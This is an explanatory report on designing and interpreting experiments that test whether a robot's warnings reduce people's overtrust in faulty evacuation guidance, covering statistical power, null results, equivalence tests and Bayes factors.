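Researchers could tell these explanations apart by keeping the warning the same, changing one other thing at a time, and checking whether the warning then has more effect. Testing a stronger message, however, would require changing the warning itself.

| Explanation | Should make the warning more effective | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Belief moves too little | A stronger message, such as "This is probably the wrong way" | Permission to leave by any door |
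| No other way in sight | A light flashing over another exit | A stronger message |
| Motives other than trust | Permission to leave by any door, or a bonus for getting out fast | A light flashing over another exit |
| The voice raises trust | The same words on a screen | A light flashing over another exit |

The flashing light is harder to interpret than the table suggests. It shows people that another exit exists, but it may also convince them that the other exit is safe. That would raise *s*, so the light could help even if the problem were that the warning had changed people's beliefs too little. In a better test, researchers would show everyone both doors on the way in and tell them that either might be locked. People would then know about the alternative without having much reason to prefer it. If the warning still did nothing, failure to notice another exit would be a very unlikely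 explanation.

It would also help to ask people at the junction how likely they think the robot is to be right (*r*) and how likely they think they are to be right themselves (*s*). People who follow the robot when *r* is above *s* are acting on their beliefs, while those who follow it when *r* is below *s* must have some other motive. But the question might itself make people stop and think, which is what the warning is meant to do. Researchers would have to leave half the participants unasked and check that they behaved the same way as the rest.

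## How to read a result of no effect

Researchers need to know that a warning failed before they try to explain why. Suppose 18 of 20 visitors follow a robot's wrong direction without a warning, and 15 of 20 follow it with one. The difference isn't statistically significant, but this null result doesn't show that the warning had no effect. If the true difference were the same size, the warning would stop 150 in every thousand visitors from following the wrong direction.

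Psychologists often treat a nonsignificant finding as a sign that there is no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles make this mistake, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it.

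### Enough people to notice

A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who follow the robot without a warning, p₂ is the share who follow it with one, and p̄ is the average of the two. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power.

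For a fall from 90% to 60%, p̄ is 0.75 and the top of the fraction is 2.84. Dividing by 0.3², or 0.09, gives about 32 people per group. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the top isn't very different, at 1.99, but the bottom is only 0.1², or 0.01, which gives about 200 people per group.

| Share following without a warning | With a warning | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | about 30 |
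| 90% | 70% | about 60 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 85% | about 690 |

An experiment with 32 people per group would probably detect the effect of a warning that stops a third of the people who would otherwise follow the robot. It would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a drop in following from 90% to 80%, although in a building with 500 people, a warning with that effect could keep 50 of them from going the wrong way.

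These power calculations are useful only if the effect size comes from outside the study, for example from a judgement about how many people a warning would have to save to be worth installing. Researchers sometimes calculate power afterwards from the effect they observed. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains that this adds little, because the calculated power depends on the p-value they already have. A study with a nonsignificant result will nearly always appear to have had low power.

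### When everybody follows

In the smoke-filled office, all 13 people who had seen the robot navigate badly still followed it, but others might not. If a quarter of all people would refuse, the chance that all 13 would follow is 0.75¹³, or about 2.4%. That is roughly the cutoff for a 95% interval, so the true share of people who would refuse could be anything from zero to about 25%.

When people are almost certain to follow a robot, there is plenty of room for following to fall, so a very strong warning would have an obvious effect. A moderate warning might have no visible effect, because it would take a lot of persuasion to change many of these people's minds.

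Suppose a warning halves the odds that a person follows the robot. If half of people follow without the warning, the odds go from 1:1 to 1:2, and following drops from 50% to 33%. If 98% follow without it, the odds go from 49:1 to 24.5:1, and following drops only from 98% to 96%. By the formula above, researchers would need about 140 people per group to detect the first drop and about 1,220 to detect the second, even though the warning is equally strong.

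Researchers would do better to test warnings where people are more divided over whether to follow the robot. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports a virtual evacuation in which the share of people who followed ranged from 75% down to 2%. It was highest when one robot led people all the way to the exit, had made no earlier mistake, and had no competition from a crowd. It was lowest when robots standing at intervals pointed people onwards while a crowd ran the other way. The first condition would suit a test of warnings quite well. If a warning halved the odds of following, the share would fall from 75% to 60%, which a study with about 150 people per group could detect. The second condition would be useless because so few people followed the robots that a warning could have little effect.

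### What the falling tone could have done

An interval around the estimated effect is more informative than the verdict "not significant". In the pothole experiment, Okamura and Yamada found that people who heard the falling tone inspected 42% of the storm checkpoints by hand, compared with 22% for people who got no warning. The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.06. The standard error of the difference is therefore

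√(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10

and the 95% interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or roughly 0 to 0.40.

The tone's effect could be anywhere from zero to about as large as the written message's apparent effect, which was a rise of 41 percentage points in manual inspection. The best single guess is 20 points, about half the effect of the message. The published comparison wasn't significant partly because the researchers adjusted for testing many pairs of groups. That adjustment is sensible, but it doesn't reduce the estimate to zero.

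Manual inspection rose significantly in the storm with the tone but not without a warning. To tell whether the tone made a difference, we need to compare the two rises, not test each group separately. The rise was 15 points larger with the tone, with a 95% interval of about −7 to 37 points, calculated from the published test statistics.

Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, show how misleading it can be to test each group separately for change. They simulated 10,000 trials of two equally good treatments. Each trial had 30 people per group, and both groups improved by the same amount on average. In 37% of the trials, one group improved significantly and the other didn't. If each group has a chance P of a significant change, this happens with probability 2P(1 − P), which reaches 50% when P is one half. Comparing the groups directly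 would show a significant difference only 5% of the time.

Even p-values that look far apart can come from similar results. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compares p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most would find convincing. The two estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from identical experiments, the gap between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error, and a gap of that size often arises by chance.

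Okamura and Yamada also tested directly whether the five groups changed by different amounts, and found that they did (p < 0.01). This means at least one group differed from the others. The obvious candidate is the group that got the written message, and the test doesn't show that the tone group differed too.

### Who heard the warning?

A manipulation check measures whether participants noticed and understood what the experimenters varied. The pothole experiment had no such check for the tone, which the thunder may have drowned out.

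An experiment needs more people to detect a warning's effect if some of them can't hear it. Suppose a warning stops 30 in every 100 people who hear it from following the robot, but an alarm drowns it out for half the participants. The share who follow the robot then falls from 90% to 75% instead of to 60%, and the number of people needed per group rises from about 30 to about 100. An experiment with only 30 people per group would probably miss the effect, and readers might conclude that people ignore warnings when half the participants never heard one.

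Boos and colleagues recommend measuring perception and understanding separately from action, by questioning at least a sample of the people involved. Behaviour alone can make a warning seem more or less effective than it was. For example, a visitor who turns right because the corridor seems brighter looks the same on camera as one who heeded the robot's warning.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with people who fail a manipulation check. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) recruited 30 people and excluded two because of a failed manipulation check and a speech-recognition problem, leaving 14 in each condition. Two exclusions probably do little harm, but groups of 14 are small. If the outcome had been whether people followed a robot, and 90% normally did, the study would have had 80% power to detect only a drop to about 42% or lower.

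Excluding many participants is riskier. People who remember a warning may be calmer or more careful than those who don't, and researchers can't identify similar people in the group that got no warning. It is safer to include everyone first, then adjust for the share who heard the warning. If the warning lowers the share of people who follow the robot by 15 percentage points overall, and half of the people given the warning heard it, the effect on those who heard it is about 15 ÷ 0.5, or 30 points. This assumes that the warning had no effect on the others, which may not be quite true, because people sometimes react to signals they can't later recall.

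### One message, one choice

A null result for one warning is weak evidence about a differently worded one. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a robot called HERB that disagreed with people about how to do a shared task. When it said "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% of participants adapted to it. In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot dropped the words "I think", and 90% adapted. The researchers reused the earlier participants as the comparison group, and an 11-point gap between groups of around 50 could easily be chance. If the gap is real, a small study of warnings would miss an effect of that size. Several participants said that the robot had been wrong or merely believed it knew best, so they heard the claim without accepting it.

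The effect of a robot's warning can depend as much on the task as on the wording. According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, some researchers found no significant difference between a playful and a factual tone, while Goetz and colleagues found that people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. The same paper lists four studies in which a robot's human likeness had no significant influence on compliance. Yet in the simulated fires and shootings, the share of people led into danger was 20 percentage points higher with the humanoid than with the other robot. Someone relying on the four null results would have expected no difference. Researchers could guard against this kind of error by testing several versions of a warning, each on some of the participants.

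Evacuation experiments also lose information when they record only one yes-or-no choice per person. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a physical experiment in which participants follow a robot to a cubicle, read an article, hear an alarm, and then choose between the robot's unfamiliar exit and the way they came in. Besides this choice, the researchers record each participant's speed, distance from the robot, reaction time and evacuation time.

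Measures like these could reveal a warning that makes people hesitate without making them leave the robot. Suppose it adds 1.5 seconds to the average pause at a junction, and pauses have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Hickey and colleagues' formula for comparing averages gives

n = 2 × 2² × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 1.5² ≈ 28

people per group, far fewer than the 200 needed to detect a ten-point fall in following. A pause doesn't save anyone by itself, of course. It would show that the warning got through, which a null result for following can't.

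The same project plans to test a robot that changes its directions during an evacuation. This is similar to an error warning because the change implies that the earlier directions were wrong.

Several choices from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because each person tends to choose consistently. If twenty people make six choices each, and the correlation between one person's choices is 0.5, the 120 choices provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. In an evacuation, anyone who reaches a dead end at the first junction also approaches the second with a different opinion of the robot.

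### Pretend danger and good manners

People in a staged emergency know they signed up for an experiment. Wagner adds that word of a fake fire can spread quickly around a university, and recommends running such studies over only a few days and nights.

Disbelief could hide a warning's effect, because someone who thinks the smoke is fake sees no risk in following a robot into a dark room. It could also exaggerate the effect, because a participant who hears "This may be the wrong way" may guess that the study is about warnings and turn round to please the researchers. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger might make people trust a faulty robot more, partly because they feel less responsible for the decision. The error could therefore go in either direction, and a null result from a fake fire doesn't necessarily underestimate how well warnings work. Asking participants afterwards whether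 they believed in the danger helps a little, although those who followed the robot to the wrong place have a good reason to claim they knew it was fake.

People may also follow a robot out of obedience as well as reliance. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested, The Christian Science Monitor reports, that participants may have followed the robot to be polite or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment. Suppose that out of 100 people, 50 follow because they rely on the robot, 40 follow only because they think the study requires it, and 10 don't follow. If a warning persuades 10 of the 50 to stop following, the share who follow falls from 90% to 80%, and detecting that takes about 200 people per group. Without the 40 obedient people, the same warning would reduce the share from 83% to 67%, and about 105 people per group would be enough. Telling participants clearly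 that they may use any door is therefore a simple way to make an experiment more sensitive.

### Evidence that an effect is absent

An experiment can show that a warning's effect is too small to matter, provided researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, but it cannot show that the effect is exactly zero. The usual method is an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) introduced to many psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*.

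Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain how to test whether an effect is small enough to ignore. Researchers first choose the largest effect they would ignore, say 10 percentage points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the warning lowers the rate of following faulty guidance by 10 points or more, and one to rule out an increase that large. If both tests are significant, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than 10 points. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10 points.

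Two invented results show the difference between finding no effect and showing that any effect is small. In a small study, 18 of 20 people follow the robot with a warning and 18 of 20 without. The rates are identical, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −16 to 16 points, so the warning could still reduce following enough to be well worth having. In a larger study, 178 of 200 follow with a warning and 180 of 200 without. The warning lowered following by one point, and the interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 4. The larger study supports the claim that the warning makes little difference, even though its rates differ slightly.

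In *Who Should I Believe?*, the healthcare robot's explanation made no significant difference to how many people chose the time the robot gave over the user's memory. But the 90% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 1, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations make no practical difference.

Showing equivalence takes a fairly large study. If 90% of people follow the robot with or without a warning, researchers need about 155 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 10 percentage points or more, and about 620 per group to rule out effects of 5 points or more. The conclusion applies only to the warning and setting they tested. Even a large study would show no effect if participants could not hear the warning, for example because the loudspeaker was unplugged.

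A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. Values well above 1 favour no effect, values well below 1 favour an effect, and values near 1 favour neither. By convention, a value of 3 counts as substantial evidence for no effect and 10 as strong evidence.

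For example, five people heard that the Georgia Tech robot was "broken again." If nine in ten people in their position would have followed it without the announcement, and the announcement had no effect, the chance that all five follow is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the announcement cut the share who follow to 60%, the chance is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these chances, about 7.6 in favor of no effect. But the published counts leave it unclear whether four or five people followed, and the Bayes factor would be lower if only four did or if the alternative were a smaller effect.

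| People who followed | No effect compared with a fall to 60% | No effect compared with a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

One person's decision changes the result from substantial evidence to almost none. Either way, we can't tell from this group whether the announcement does nothing or stops a tenth of people. Researchers usually spread the alternative hypothesis over a range of effects instead of picking one, but they still have to choose the range, and Pawel and colleagues want them to choose it before collecting any data.

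Equivalence tests and Bayes factors can show that null results are weaker evidence of no effect than they seem. Pawel and colleagues applied both methods to 15 null results that a large cancer biology project had tried to repeat. The project counted a repeat as a success if both it and the original study found a nonsignificant result, and 11 met that rule. Only four were successes under an equivalence test with a generous margin, and only one had a Bayes factor above 3 in favor of no effect in both the original study and the repeat.

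### An experiment that separates the failures

A warning can fail because people don't hear it, don't believe it, or can't use it. A single experiment could distinguish these causes by measuring whether people heard the warning, believed it, and could act on it, and then removing the obstacles one at a time.

A robot would lead participants through a virtual building where about three-quarters of people normally follow it. Participants would know that they could leave by any door. When the alarm sounded, the robot would point the wrong way. Half of the participants would hear "This may be the wrong way", and the other half would hear a message of the same length, in the same voice, but with no expression of doubt, such as "This is the way I am going."

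The experiment would have four stages, with different people in each. In the first, the alarm rings throughout. In the second, it pauses while the robot speaks, and the robot's screen also shows the words. The third keeps these changes and adds a tour beforehand, during which the robot's warnings prove correct. The fourth also shows people both exits on the way in and tells them that either might be locked. Each stage needs its own group that gets no warning from the robot, because seeing a second exit could by itself change where people go.

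At the junction, half of the participants, chosen at random, would estimate the chance that the robot is right, so researchers can check whether being asked changes what people do. Afterwards, everyone would pick the robot's message from a list that includes messages it never gave.

| Why the warning fails | Can people pick out the message? | Their estimate that the robot is right | Stage at which following should first fall |
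|---|---|---|---|
| Unheard | Mostly not | Same as without a warning | Second |
| Disbelieved | Yes | Same as without a warning | Third |
| Unusable | Yes | Lower than without a warning | Fourth |

The estimates matter because the stages build on one another. If the fourth stage is the first in which fewer people follow the robot, the second exit may have been all they needed, and the tour may have been unnecessary. A lower estimate in the second stage would show that people already believed the warning before the tour. In the third stage, people who have learned that the robot warns them before mistakes may trust it more when it gives no warning, so researchers should check whether any gap comes from fewer people following with the warning or more people following without it.

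Two further groups, bringing the total to ten, would get correct directions in the fourth stage, one with the warning and one without. Comparing them would show whether the warning also makes people less likely to follow good guidance.

Each stage must be large enough to compare its effect with those of other stages. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* explains that tests of whether an effect differs between groups usually have low power. If the warning does nothing in one stage and lowers following from 75% to 55% in the next, detecting the difference between those two effects takes about 160 people per group, or 1,600 in all. That number is manageable online but too large for an experiment in a smoke-filled hallway. Wagner proposes starting with large simulations and taking only the most promising factors into realistic experiments. Here, that would mean repeating only the stage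 where the warning first worked, using a real robot in a real corridor and enough people to make a second null result informative.
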